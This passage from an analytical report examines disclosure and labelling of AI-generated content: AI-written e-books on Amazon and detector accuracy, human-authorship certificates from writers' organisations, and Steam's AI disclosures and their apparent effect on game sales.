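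Dilution would produce this pattern, but the researchers describe their comparisons as "associational". Genres differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and one exception among eight is weak evidence about the cause. The study also cannot show what a label would do, because none of the 14,419 novels disclosed AI use to readers, which left no labelled group for comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that not disclosing AI use may have helped the AI books, but say they lack the data to test this. The study does not show that the novelists lied to Amazon either, since any of them may have ticked "yes" on a form that readers never see.

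The results depend on the detector, but at every cut-off the researchers tried, the flagged novels' share of revenue was smaller than their share of titles. Novels with more than 10% flagged text made up 24.9% of titles and earned 15.2% of revenue. Those with more than 50% made up 15.0% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue.

A separate measure suggests that the detector found a real difference. The researchers searched the novels for phrases that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. Among the 50 highest earners in each group, these rare phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the heavily flagged novels and 37.7% in the novels with no flags.

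The group with up to 25% flagged text is less reliable. At Pangram's published error rate, about one human-written novel in nine would contain at least one false flag, as estimated in the first section. Wrongly flagged human novels would then make up nearly half of this group. The heavily flagged group could include novels that novelists drafted in full and had a chatbot polish, because Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every passage that Pangram did not label human-written. Amazon's rule does not require novelists to declare such polishing.

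### Most new e-books contain some AI text

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books across all 30 of its e-book categories. They found about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Non-fiction grew fastest, with monthly releases of travel e-books rising ninefold. According to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), Amazon told the New York Times that its internal figures did not show a tripling, but it would not share them.

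Official registration figures are inconclusive. The number of new ISBNs, the book trade's identifiers, fell between 2023 and 2024, but self-publishers often don't use them. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite later figures showing a 38.7% rise in self-published titles with ISBNs in 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel also ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 e-books. It flagged almost none of the books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mislabels human writing, because nearly every flag on a book that old would be a mistake. The flagged share rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

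A calculation that uses no detector gives a similar result. If AI accounts for all the growth since 2022, its share of new releases is

(releases now − releases in 2022) / releases now

With 300,000 releases a month now and 100,000 in 2022, that is 200,000 / 300,000, or 67%.

This is far above the 20% that Chakrabarty and colleagues found among novels, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Reimers and Waldfogel classed a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of its preview, and they included non-fiction and books that nobody bought. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted a novel only if more than a quarter of its full text was flagged, and they left out books that barely sold. Their figure is also an average over more than three years.

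Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books attract 61% fewer ratings than other books, after allowing for category and release month. AI books also had a lower average star rating, at 4.22 against 4.46. Most of the gap in the number of ratings came from differences between authors. Those who took up AI tended to be inexperienced or to have written less popular books before, and when the researchers compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. A label would therefore help buyers guess how popular a book would be, but largely because of who uses AI, and it would help less as better authors adopted it.

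The two studies' findings about harm to human writers are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were active before the chatbots arrived have published more since 2023, and conclude that AI has not displaced them. They also estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Both findings are consistent with a fall in revenue per book. For example, an established novelist can release three books a year instead of two and earn less from each, while readers enjoy the extra choice.

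### How well Amazon could check the answers

Detectors have become good at recognising text written entirely by AI. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a comparison by Jabarian and Imas in which the detector Pangram was almost always right on medium and long texts. It also remained accurate on text altered by "humanisers", programs that reword AI text to avoid detection. In Pangram's own tests, the version used on the novels missed 0.14% of AI texts.

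In a shop this large, even a very low error rate would affect some authors. If 40% of 300,000 new e-books a month are human-written, Pangram's published false positive rate of 0.04% would wrongly flag 48 of them a month. A rate of 1% would wrongly flag 1,200. Each of those authors would need a way to appeal.

The right verdict is less obvious for edited and mixed texts. Pangram correctly found signs of AI when it flagged about 80% of the lightly AI-edited abstracts described in the first section. But if Amazon treated the same verdict on a novel as proof of a false declaration, it would punish an author for editing that the rule allows. Conversely, if an author thoroughly rewrites a chatbot's chapter, a detector may classify it as human-written even though the rule still requires a declaration.

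It is also unclear how common mixed texts are. Reimers and Waldfogel report that Pangram classified only about 5% of previews as partly AI and nearly all the others as entirely AI or entirely human. Perhaps few authors mix the two within 1,000 words, or perhaps the detector tends to classify texts as entirely one or the other. Dibia did not try to estimate how many books in each category were AI-written, because detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced.

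Sellers have also had little reason so far to try to evade AI detectors. If Amazon used one to label or remove books, some sellers would run each chapter through the same software and reword it until it passed. Detectors would then probably make more mistakes than they do in today's tests.

### The label that reviewers write

Without an AI label, some readers warn each other in reviews. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that an AI had written the book, and a second model and a human check tested the scoring. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews made the allegation, but in the category for books about generative AI, 35.1% did (13 of 37). Gardening came second with 5.7%.

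The 35.1% figure is rough because it rests on 37 reviews of at most nine books. The sample also favours reviews that other shoppers had voted helpful, and half the sample is one-star reviews. It therefore shows the criticism a buyer is most likely to see, which may differ from what most readers think.

Dibia separates two kinds of suspicion. "Corroborated" suspicion arises when several reviewers of one book independently give evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who does not exist. Buyers can check this evidence, so these reviews can serve as an AI label. Such reviews were concentrated on a few self-published books about generative AI. "Ambient" suspicion is the use of "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic prose. The accusations against books older than ChatGPT, mentioned in the first section, were ambient.

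Readers who are wary of AI writing in general can wrongly suspect an author who writes plainly or badly without AI. Authors who write about AI are also at risk, because the subject makes readers think of AI authorship. Dibia cannot tell how much of the 35.1% comes from this effect and how much from the category actually containing more AI-written books.

Reviews also come too late for the first buyers and are easy to miss. The book most often accused of being AI-written still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews made that accusation. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, which suggests that they mainly notice bad AI books and would not flag a competent AI-written romance.

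If a reviewer wrongly accuses an author of using AI, the author has few ways to respond. Amazon does not show readers the author's answer to its question about AI use, so the author can only deny the charge or obtain a human-made certificate from an outside organisation. A denial may not be enough. Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over AI allegations even though its author denied them.

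### Should readers see the declaration?

The best reason for hiding the declaration is that it encourages sellers to answer honestly. While readers cannot see the answer, the revenue a seller loses by declaring AI use (L in the first section's inequality) is close to zero, so even a small risk of removal is a reason to tell Amazon the truth. If Amazon showed readers the answers without checking them, L would rise while the expected penalty for lying (p × F) stayed the same. Honest authors would lose sales to authors who lied, and Amazon would learn less about its catalogue as more authors falsely ticked "no".

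Pen names make this problem worse. A reader who feels deceived by one of Hart's 21 names may avoid it and then unknowingly buy from another. Getting caught therefore does little damage to a seller's reputation. Amazon is better placed than readers to connect the names because it asks authors to verify their identity, according to its *KDP Help Center Home*.

The answer Amazon collects would also make a crude label. If the label showed only a "yes", it would not distinguish a novelist who had generated a cover with AI from a seller who had generated 200 novels. If authors answered honestly, a large share of new e-books would carry the label, including many whose authors had done most of the writing themselves.

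Readers, however, lack this information when they need it most. The AI books in the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel tested averaged only six ratings each, so a buyer often has little more than the cover and a preview to go on. A declaration would be there from the first day a book was on sale. It might matter less to subscribers of Kindle Unlimited, now called Kindle+, who pay a flat fee and can give up on a book at no extra cost. Authors who write without AI have a financial interest in the label, especially if AI books are reducing their earnings per book. The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, wants both platforms and authors to label AI-generated books.

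Hiding the declaration protects authors who use AI and admit it to Amazon, but it also leaves honest authors who don't use AI exposed to reviewers' guesses that they do. Showing their "no" on the product page would at least make their claim visible, though readers would have reason to believe it only if Amazon checked.

There is a strong case for keeping today's unverified answers secret, but a much weaker case against publishing a narrower label that Amazon backed with checks. Amazon could publish only the answer about the text, not the cover, and start by checking the books on which detectors are most reliable. Rogelberg reports that nearly 1,000 of the 14,419 novels had more than 90% of their text flagged. If an author had answered "no" for such a book, Amazon could ask for an earlier draft before putting it on sale, since its guidelines already allow it to request more information. Most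 authors who had only used a chatbot to polish their prose could provide one.

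## Certificates that a person wrote the book

Mia Ballard first self-published *Shy Girl*, the horror novel that Hachette withdrew over AI allegations. Ballard, who denied using AI to write it, released it in February 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), and it reached the top of Amazon's horror chart that spring. *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026) reports suspicions as early as May 2025, when a Reddit user noticed odd formatting and wondered whether AI had written the whole book.

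Wildfire, a Hachette imprint, bought the novel directly from Ballard and released it in Britain that November. Another imprint, Orbit, planned a US edition for spring 2026. Then a long Reddit post and a three-hour YouTube video spread the accusations, and in March 2026 the New York Times took evidence of AI use to Hachette. A day later Hachette cancelled the US edition, citing a thorough review, and withdrew the British one.

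The public evidence came from the prose. Dorn describes strange sentence patterns and more than 180 uses of the word "sharp", and Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found the book largely AI-generated. Such evidence may show that a book contains a chatbot's sentences, but not who put them there. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Ballard said her writing was original but that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without telling her. She also said she was pursuing legal action.

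Publishers' contracts do not clearly settle such a case. Penguin Random House, the only one of the five biggest publishers to answer Publishers Weekly's questions, requires "original" work. But a paragraph written by a chatbot might count as original if it copies nobody, and it is unclear from the word whether an author is responsible for an editor's changes. The company has trained its editors to discuss AI use with authors.

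Hachette's checks before publication also did not establish whether a person wrote *Shy Girl*. No literary agent vetted the book, because Wildfire dealt with Ballard directly. A publishing employee told Dorn that layoffs across the industry had mostly hit managing editors and copy editors, and that the remaining staff sometimes skip steps. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy doubted that nobody at Hachette had seen the online accusations, since online chatter is the main reason for a publisher to buy a self-published book. Speaking to Publishers Weekly, the researcher Rachel Noorda asked how authors who have not used AI will prove it as accusations spread.

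Certificates of human authorship are an attempt to answer Noorda. They mark human-written books and leave all others unmarked, which is the reverse of an AI label.

### How an author gets the Authors Guild's mark

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored certificate for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. Any author of a book published in the United States can apply, wherever they live. The guild also invites applications for unpublished manuscripts and books of any age, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*.

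A novelist who is not a Guild member creates an account, proves their identity through an online checking service and pays $10 per title. The novelist then enters the book's details, signs a licence agreement and receives a numbered mark. If a book has several authors, each must sign before any of them can use the mark. Members pay nothing, and the Guild has already verified their identity.

In the agreement, the novelist promises that human beings wrote the text, except for a trivial amount. Software may correct spelling and grammar word by word, compile the index or suggest a title, but the book no longer qualifies if software rewrites whole sentences. Amazon's rule is looser. An author who wrote a draft and had a chatbot polish it throughout could truthfully tell Amazon that the text is not AI-generated, but could not certify the book.

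The rule on planning is less clear. In March 2026 the Guild's terms expressly allowed authors to use AI for brainstorming and outlining. Some authors objected, and the Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* conceded that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity. The Guild deleted both words from its definition. It now accepts AI brainstorming only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of the scheme. But the definition still covers only the text, so a novelist who took the plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence could arguably sign the certification truthfully.

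The Guild does not examine the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI writing. It relies on the identity check and a limit of ten titles a year per author, which an author can exceed only with special permission. At ten titles a year, Coral Hart would need 20 years to certify the romances she produced in one year.

The Guild protects the logo as a certification mark, a type of trademark that others may use only on goods that meet the owner's standard. A person who prints the logo without a licence infringes the trademark. An author who gets a licence by making a false statement also breaches the agreement. Either could face a claim of consumer fraud and have to pay damages. The Guild plans to send legal warnings, ask shops to remove books and sue if it has to.

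The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* let authors put the mark on the cover, in marketing and in a shop's product description. Authors do not have to print the registration number beside the mark, so a buyer who wants to check it has to look up the title in the Guild's public database. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026.

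### The same logo in Britain and Canada

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, launched its own Human Authored scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. Both worked with the Guild, and both rely on the author's signed declaration, but their rules differ from the Guild's:

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
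| Who can apply | Any author published there | Society members | Union members |
| Year of publication | Any | 2020 or later | 2020 or later |
| AI for brainstorming | Only at a very high level | Allowed | Allowed |
| Latest count | Over 3,000 authors, 5,000 titles (March 2026) | Over 1,400 authors, 2,000 titles (September 2026) | Nearly 100 authors (the morning after launch) |

The British figures come from Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026), and the British rule on brainstorming comes from Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* also expressly permits AI outlining, a permission the Guild removed from its own terms. A novelist who wrote from a chatbot's detailed outline could therefore use the logo in Canada but might be breaking the spirit of the American scheme. Readers who see the logo cannot easily tell which rule the author followed.

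The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the scheme to books by a single author for now. The union will not advise authors whether a particular book qualifies, so each author has to decide before signing.

John Degen, who worked on the Canadian launch, had already declared a mystery novel of his own under the British scheme. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (Degen, 2026), he writes that he has years of drafts to support his declaration but does not want to take part in a contest to prove himself human. He says the mark is a promise to the reader and is not about proof.

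### What a false promise costs

Readers learn something from a promise only if it costs a dishonest author more than an honest one. Let G be the extra revenue that the mark brings and c the cost of applying for it. An honest author applies if G is greater than c. The seller of an AI-written book must also consider the expected cost of getting caught, p × F in the first section's inequality. The mark therefore attracts honest authors and deters dishonest ones only when

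c < G < c + p × F

Honest and dishonest authors both pay the $10 fee, which is part of c, so it does not separate them. Suppose the mark adds $200 to a novel's revenue, and an author who is caught lying loses $10,000. An honest author gains $190 after the fee. A dishonest one gains the same amount but risks the $10,000, so lying loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 1.9%. If the mark added $1,000, that chance would have to exceed 9.9%, so a mark that readers value more needs more policing.

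The Guild denies that its scheme is merely an honour system. It argues that authors make similar promises to their publishers in every book contract, and that publishers rely on them without checking because a false promise has legal consequences. But a publisher that discovers a breach may have lost an advance and a print run, so it has good reason to sue. A reader who paid $5 for an e-book does not have the same reason, so the Guild must act instead. It expects to need at least one person to monitor misuse and says enforcement costs could reach six figures. Suing over one self-published romance could easily cost more than the book had earned, and the Guild would have to establish how the author wrote it. Asking a shop to remove the book would be cheaper.

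The identity check makes the threat more credible because the Guild knows who is behind each registration and could refuse that seller further licences under any pen name.

Auditors use a different method to deter lying. Books by People, which began with four small British presses, originally certified publishers. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), the certifier read sample titles and reviewed each publisher's editorial practices, and it rejected AI detectors as too easy to fool and too error-prone. A publisher with good general practices could pass such a review and still buy a book like *Shy Girl*.

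Books by People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* now describes a short review of every title, based on accounts of how the author created it, the manuscript's history and "signature analysis". An honest author who saves drafts already has much of this evidence, but a dishonest one has to fake it. Retyping an 80,000-word chatbot novel at 40 words a minute to create a convincing file history would take about 33 hours. A seller might do that for one promising book, but 200 books would take more than 6,600 hours.

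Drafts may not remain good evidence that a person wrote a book, because a chatbot can write a rough draft as easily as a finished one, and software could simulate months of revisions. Audits of drafts also burden some honest authors, such as those who write by hand and throw the pages away, or who save each day's work over the previous day's.

An audit's usefulness also depends on the standard it applies. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) described a planned service called Authortegrity, which would test manuscripts with software and then have a person verify the result. Its threshold for "human-authored" was 50% human-created content, so a novelist could have let a chatbot write half the book and still received a certificate.

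### Does the mark sell books?

No study has measured whether Human Authored or any similar certificate changes a book's sales or readers' trust in it. The Guild calls its mark a competitive advantage, and Dillon reports that members at a romantic novelists' conference were enthusiastic, but both describe the authors' side of the market rather than the readers'. Authors may well want the mark out of pride, or to protest against AI companies, even if it doesn't increase sales.

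If the mark brings sellers almost no gain, sellers of AI books have little reason to claim it falsely. The mark could then be accurate mainly because it has no commercial value, and its record so far would be weak evidence that it would stay accurate if readers began to look for it.

Comparing the sales of certified and uncertified books would not show whether the certificate affects sales, because authors who apply for one probably also work harder to promote their books. As with audiobook labels, testing the effect would require an experiment that offered the same book with and without the certificate.

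### Human authors without the mark

The novelist Graham Edwards joined the British scheme but could not register his older books because they came out before 2020. In *Proud to be a Human Author* (Edwards, 2026), he worries that some readers will take the missing logo as a sign of AI. The scheme's official answer is that a lack of registration does not imply a book involved AI.

For now that answer is right, because so few books carry the mark. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite 4.17 million titles registered with ISBNs in the United States in 2025. Even if all 5,000 titles the Guild had certified by March 2026 came from that year, they would be about one in 830 of the total.

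If certificates became common, a book without one would be less likely to be human-written. Suppose people wrote 6,000 of 10,000 new novels. Without any certificates, a randomly chosen novel has a 60% chance of being human-written. If half of the human authors certify their books and nobody cheats, 3,000 of the 7,000 unmarked novels are human-written, or 43%. If nine in ten certify, the figure falls to 13%. Readers would then be right to suspect an unmarked book, which would hurt the human authors who had not certified theirs.

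Some of those authors could not join even if they wanted to, because the British and Canadian schemes exclude non-members, though the Society of Authors hopes to admit them later. Degen writes that public accusations of AI use have fallen largely on emerging authors of colour, and detectors have a record of wrongly flagging non-native speakers of English. Emerging authors are probably also less likely to belong to a professional body. The writers who most need a certificate may therefore find it hardest to get in Britain and Canada, though in the United States they can get one by paying the $10 fee.

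The Guild would prefer labels on books that contain significant amounts of AI text, and has campaigned since 2023 for a law to require them. It offers the certificate in the meantime because its members asked for a way to distinguish their work.

### A disclosure clause instead of a sticker

Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket "AI-free" sticker was unworkable, and that they instead adopted a model contract with a disclosure requirement. Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark.

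The Human Authored schemes give some support to the Austrian objection. The Guild had to rewrite its definition soon after opening the scheme to the public, and its Canadian partner still uses a different one. A sticker for the whole book would also have to cover the publisher's own work. Hachette uses AI for what it calls "operational" tasks, such as short marketing texts, and admits that these can be hard to separate from "creative" ones.

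A disclosure clause allows for books that fall between human-written and AI-generated. An author can report that a chatbot suggested chapter titles or rewrote a scene, and the publisher can decide whether to accept that, ask for changes or inform readers. This is more precise than a promise of "original" work. But it might not have saved *Shy Girl*, because if Ballard's account is true, she would have reported no AI use in good faith. To catch a case like hers, the clause would have to require authors to ask everyone who edited the manuscript whether they used AI.

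Authors also need to believe that they will not lose the contract if they answer honestly. One agent told Dorn that he saw no point in representing AI-written work. If every publisher felt the same about any use of AI, the loss from declaring (L in the first section's inequality) would be the whole contract, and authors who had used AI would be tempted to hide it. Hannah Bowman, who chairs the Association of American Literary Agents' committee on AI, wants every party to be open, which would require publishers to disclose their own use of AI to authors.

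Readers learn nothing from the clause unless the publisher passes the information on. The clause also doesn't cover self-published authors, who produced about 84% of the titles registered with ISBNs in the United States in 2025.

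## Steam: an AI disclosure on the store page

Steam is the largest shop for PC games. Valve, the company that runs it, asks every developer about generative AI before a game goes on sale. Amazon keeps such answers private, but Valve publishes much of each one on the game's store page. Steam's record therefore shows how self-declaration works when shoppers can read the answers.

### What developers declare

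Valve announced the rule in January 2024 and promised to show shoppers "much of your disclosure" (GamingOnLinux, *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam*, 2024). Developers disclose AI use in a questionnaire they complete before Valve reviews the game. The questionnaire has one part on general content, which produces age ratings, another on sex and violence, and a last part on generative AI, according to Valve's documentation (*Content Survey*).

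The AI part separates "pre-generated" content from "live-generated" content. Pre-generated content is anything that developers create with the help of AI tools before release, such as a painted background or a synthetic voice line. Live-generated content is anything that an AI system creates while the game is running, such as a shopkeeper's replies that come from a language model.

Valve requires pre-generated AI content, like everything else in a game, to be legal, to match the marketing and not to infringe anyone's rights. For live-generated content, which reviewers cannot check before release, the developer must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Players can report illegal live-generated content with a button in the Steam overlay, a panel that opens on top of the game. Valve does not accept games that generate adults-only sexual content live.

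In January 2026 Valve rewrote its AI disclosure form. The original rule gave code as an example of pre-generated content. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new text, which says efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus". Valve wants to know about content that ships with the game "and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* adds that marketing materials count too.

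The rewrite makes the rule easier to follow, but it leaves out code, a large use of AI. A developer who has a chatbot write all the code can apparently answer "no" if every picture is drawn by hand, while a single AI-made texture requires a "yes" even if the developer wrote all the code.

Valve's rule depends on whether players will see or hear the result, while Amazon's rule for e-books depends on who made the first draft. Valve's phrase "with the help of AI tools" seems to cover AI-assisted work as well as AI-generated work. An artist who sketches a castle and has an AI finish it should therefore declare the castle if it appears in the game. If the picture is only a guide for the team's artists, it needs no declaration.

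Shoppers can read the developer's own description of how it used AI under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". The description may be one line about some paintings or a paragraph on how the team used AI for voices and translation.

### Who checks the answers

Valve's reviewers compare the survey with the store page and the build (the version of the game the developer submits). The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Valve reaffirmed on 3 November 2026 that reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use. Valve's documentation does not explain how a reviewer can recognise an AI-made texture, and it sets no specific penalty for a false answer about AI.

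The reviewers are also short of time. Valve normally tests a build within three to five days, but by November reviews were taking up to 12 business days, according to VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). Valve blamed much of the delay on games that failed and had to be reviewed again. Developers must now run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, mark at least five screenshots as gameplay, and check that achievements and online saves work. These rules are meant to catch faulty builds, not AI content, but they may leave reviewers more time for everything else.

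At the end of the month, Valve cancelled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest, its festival of game demos, because of the volume of submissions. Valve did not mention AI in the announcement. In October, PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* had quoted Valve as saying "we don't want to be gatekeepers" about which tools developers choose.

After Valve approves a game, the developer can edit the survey only by contacting Steam Support and explaining the change. This stops developers from quietly deleting a disclosure after launch, but it also makes adding one slightly harder.

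### From 1.7% of new games to more than half

A community analysis of 63,600 releases found AI disclosures on 1.7% of new games in January 2024 and 49.9% in October 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). The share was 26.4% in October 2025, according to 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026). Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports 2,790 disclosures in November 2026, or 53% of that month's releases.

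Measuring from January 2024 exaggerates the growth, because most of that month's games had gone through review before the disclosure question existed. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. The share with a disclosure jumped to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the rule came out. It has grown about sevenfold since then, compared with 29-fold since January 2024. That is still faster than expected. Fragwyz projected from the data up to July that disclosures would reach half of new releases in 2027 or 2028.

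GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives yearly totals from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's catalogue:

| Year | New games | With an AI disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

Games without a disclosure numbered 16,194 in 2024, 16,493 in 2025 and 17,243 in the first eleven months of 2026. Games with a disclosure account for 91% of the increase in total games since 2025. Some of the growth in disclosures may come from better reporting, since developers who used AI without saying so in 2024 may now declare it. But that would have reduced the number of games without a disclosure, which rose.

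GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, a separate count, gives a share of 41.0% for 2026 and slightly lower shares than SteamDB for the earlier years. It excludes adults-only games, whose pages are visible only to signed-in users. GaugeDB cautions that a game without a disclosure may still contain AI.

### What buyers learn when half the shelf carries the label

A shopper who sees only the disclosure heading learns little about how much of the game an AI made. The heading appears on major releases such as *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*, and on thousands of games that almost nobody plays. A shopper who avoids every labelled game now misses half of new releases.

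As labels spread, their absence becomes more informative. Suppose that 10% of games without a disclosure reach 100 reviews, a modest success, and that 5.5% of games with one do, which is roughly the ratio that fragwyz found. When 7% of new games had the label, the average chance of success would have been 9.7%. A shopper could learn almost nothing from a missing label, because nearly every game lacked one. With the label on half of all games, the average is about 7.8%, so a missing label raises the estimate by about as much as a label lowers it. However, a label may also be missing because a dishonest developer left it off.

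The developer's description is more useful than the heading. Fragwyz compared the text for 138 successful games, with at least 1,000 reviews each, and 400 randomly chosen failures, with fewer than 50:

| What the disclosure contains | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| AI art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| AI translation | 18% | 6% |
| Ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |
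| Words that play down AI's role | 59% | 41% |
| Assurance that people checked the output | 21% | 12% |

A description of how AI was used is more useful than a bare "yes" to a buyer who objects to AI pictures but accepts AI translation. But developers of successful games also write their disclosures more carefully. One disclosure emphasised that the game did not use AI-generated art. Another said only that generative AI "may have been used", which does not tell a buyer whether it was. Valve checks for a disclosure, but nothing obliges the developer to say how many of the game's pictures an AI made.

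*Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports that players have asked for a filter that excludes AI games, and that art is the most common declared use. A filter based on the yes-or-no answer would treat a game with an AI-translated menu the same as a game full of generated art. If the form had separate boxes for art, voices, writing and translation, players could filter out only the uses they object to.

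### How labelled games sell

Game Oracle, a company that analyses the games market, estimates that games with an AI disclosure get about half as many reviews as comparable games without one. Burton (2025) explains the method in *AI in Games*, and PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports the results. The sample was 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. Only developers know their sales, so Burton counted the reviews each game received in its first month, when most sales happen.

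Before any adjustment, games with a disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the rest. Those averages are almost certainly medians, since a few hits with thousands of reviews would pull a mean far higher. Among games with at least 100 reviews, those without a disclosure also had a median rating about 4% higher.

Burton then drew a diagram of everything likely to influence both AI use and sales, and used it to compare games that were alike in publisher, developer experience and type. Games with a disclosure received about 53% fewer reviews than similar games without one. The raw gap, a median of four reviews against seven, is 43%. A median and a modelled estimate are not strictly comparable, but the gap did not shrink. Controlling for experience should have narrowed the gap if labelled games did badly only because beginners use more AI. Reimers and Waldfogel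 found that the gap did narrow on Kindle when they compared books by the same author.

The loss was concentrated among promising games. Game Oracle found that AI made no difference for weak games, but put the drop for established studios at 40% to 60%. A small effect on weak games would be hard to detect, because a game that would have had two reviews loses only one if its count halves, and that could easily happen by chance.

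Fragwyz's census also found that games with an AI disclosure did worse than others released in the same month. They were about 55% as likely to reach 100 reviews, which Fragwyz estimates corresponds to about 3,000 sales. This comparison is cruder because it does not control for publisher or experience, but it covers almost every release rather than a selection. The ratio had not improved in two years, even though AI tools had improved over that time.

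Total sales of labelled games have still grown. Their share of units sold, again estimated from reviews, rose from between 3% and 6% in 2024 to between 10% and 27% from late 2025 onwards. That share varies widely because a few hits dominate the market. The top 1% of games earn about 94% of estimated revenue, and in a typical quarter two titles earn around half or more of the revenue from all labelled games.

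GamesRadar+ presents most AI games as having no audience, citing figures from the research firm Alinea Analytics. Of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched in one month, 83% never had more than ten people playing at once. That count includes releases without AI, and too many releases had so few players for AI games to account for them all.

### Three explanations for the gap

Game Oracle calls its result an "AI stigma", which implies that shoppers see the label and leave. The ratings give this some support. If AI made games much worse, buyers should have rated them much lower, but the difference in ratings was small compared with the difference in the number of reviews. However, the ratings comparison covers only games that had already found an audience, and people who dislike AI had mostly avoided the AI games. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* rightly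 notes that the findings do not prove that players are avoiding AI games.

Games that rely on AI may simply be worse. A developer who generates pictures because there is no money for an artist probably has little money for testing, music or advertising either. Such a game would sell badly even without a label. The fragwyz data fit this account, since the games that failed relied more heavily on generated art and their developers wrote shorter disclosures.

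Burton calculated that, to explain away the penalty, a hidden factor of this kind would have to multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and independently cut reviews by 22%. Simple arithmetic suggests that the 22% is too low. Suppose the hidden factor is a tiny art budget, which every AI game has and no other game does. If a tiny budget cuts reviews by 22%, AI games would have 22% fewer reviews, not 53% fewer. The published figures may describe what it would take to make the gap statistically uncertain, not to remove it. A factor that explained the whole gap would have to halve a game's reviews, which a tiny art budget could plausibly do.

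Careful studios may also declare less AI than they use. If successful games are less likely to disclose it, labelled games can average fewer reviews even if AI has no effect on sales. Suppose 1,000 strong games have 100 reviews each, 1,000 weak games have ten each, and half of each group uses AI. All 500 weak games that use AI disclose it, but only 100 of the 500 strong ones do. The labelled games then average 25 reviews, 63% fewer than the unlabelled games, which average about 68. Controlling for publisher and experience would remove some of this gap, but only to the extent that those two factors identify the strong games.

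Fragwyz's evidence casts doubt on Burton's assumption that developers answer truthfully, which rested on the view that defying the shop that controls most of their income would be riskier. Using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning games with a disclosure had added it after release. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added its disclosure 20 months after release. Many of the additions came around the January 2026 rewrite, after Burton had finished counting, so Burton probably counted some successful AI games as games without AI. That would make the 53% too large. Some developers, though, may have had no reason to disclose earlier, because they added AI content in an update.

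### A test that keeps the game the same

A researcher could use the late labels to separate the explanations, because the game stays the same while its store page changes. They could count each game's new reviews for eight weeks before and after the label appeared, then do the same for unlabelled games of similar age, price and popularity. Suppose the labelled games fall from 200 reviews to 150, keeping 75%, and the others fall from 200 to 180, keeping 90%. Dividing 75 by 90 gives 83%, so the label would have reduced sales by about 17%. Neither a poor game nor a studio's earlier silence could cause that drop, since both were there before the label.

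*Three years of AI on Steam* records when games added AI labels but does not compare their sales before and after. The cluster of labels added around January 2026 would help a study that did, because developers responding to a rule change did not time the label for its effect on sales. Other developers may have added the label after players caught them using AI, which would make it hard to separate the label's effect from that of the bad publicity. Late buyers may also differ from the fans who buy in the first week, and a study of higher-earning games would not show how labels affect sales of weaker ones.

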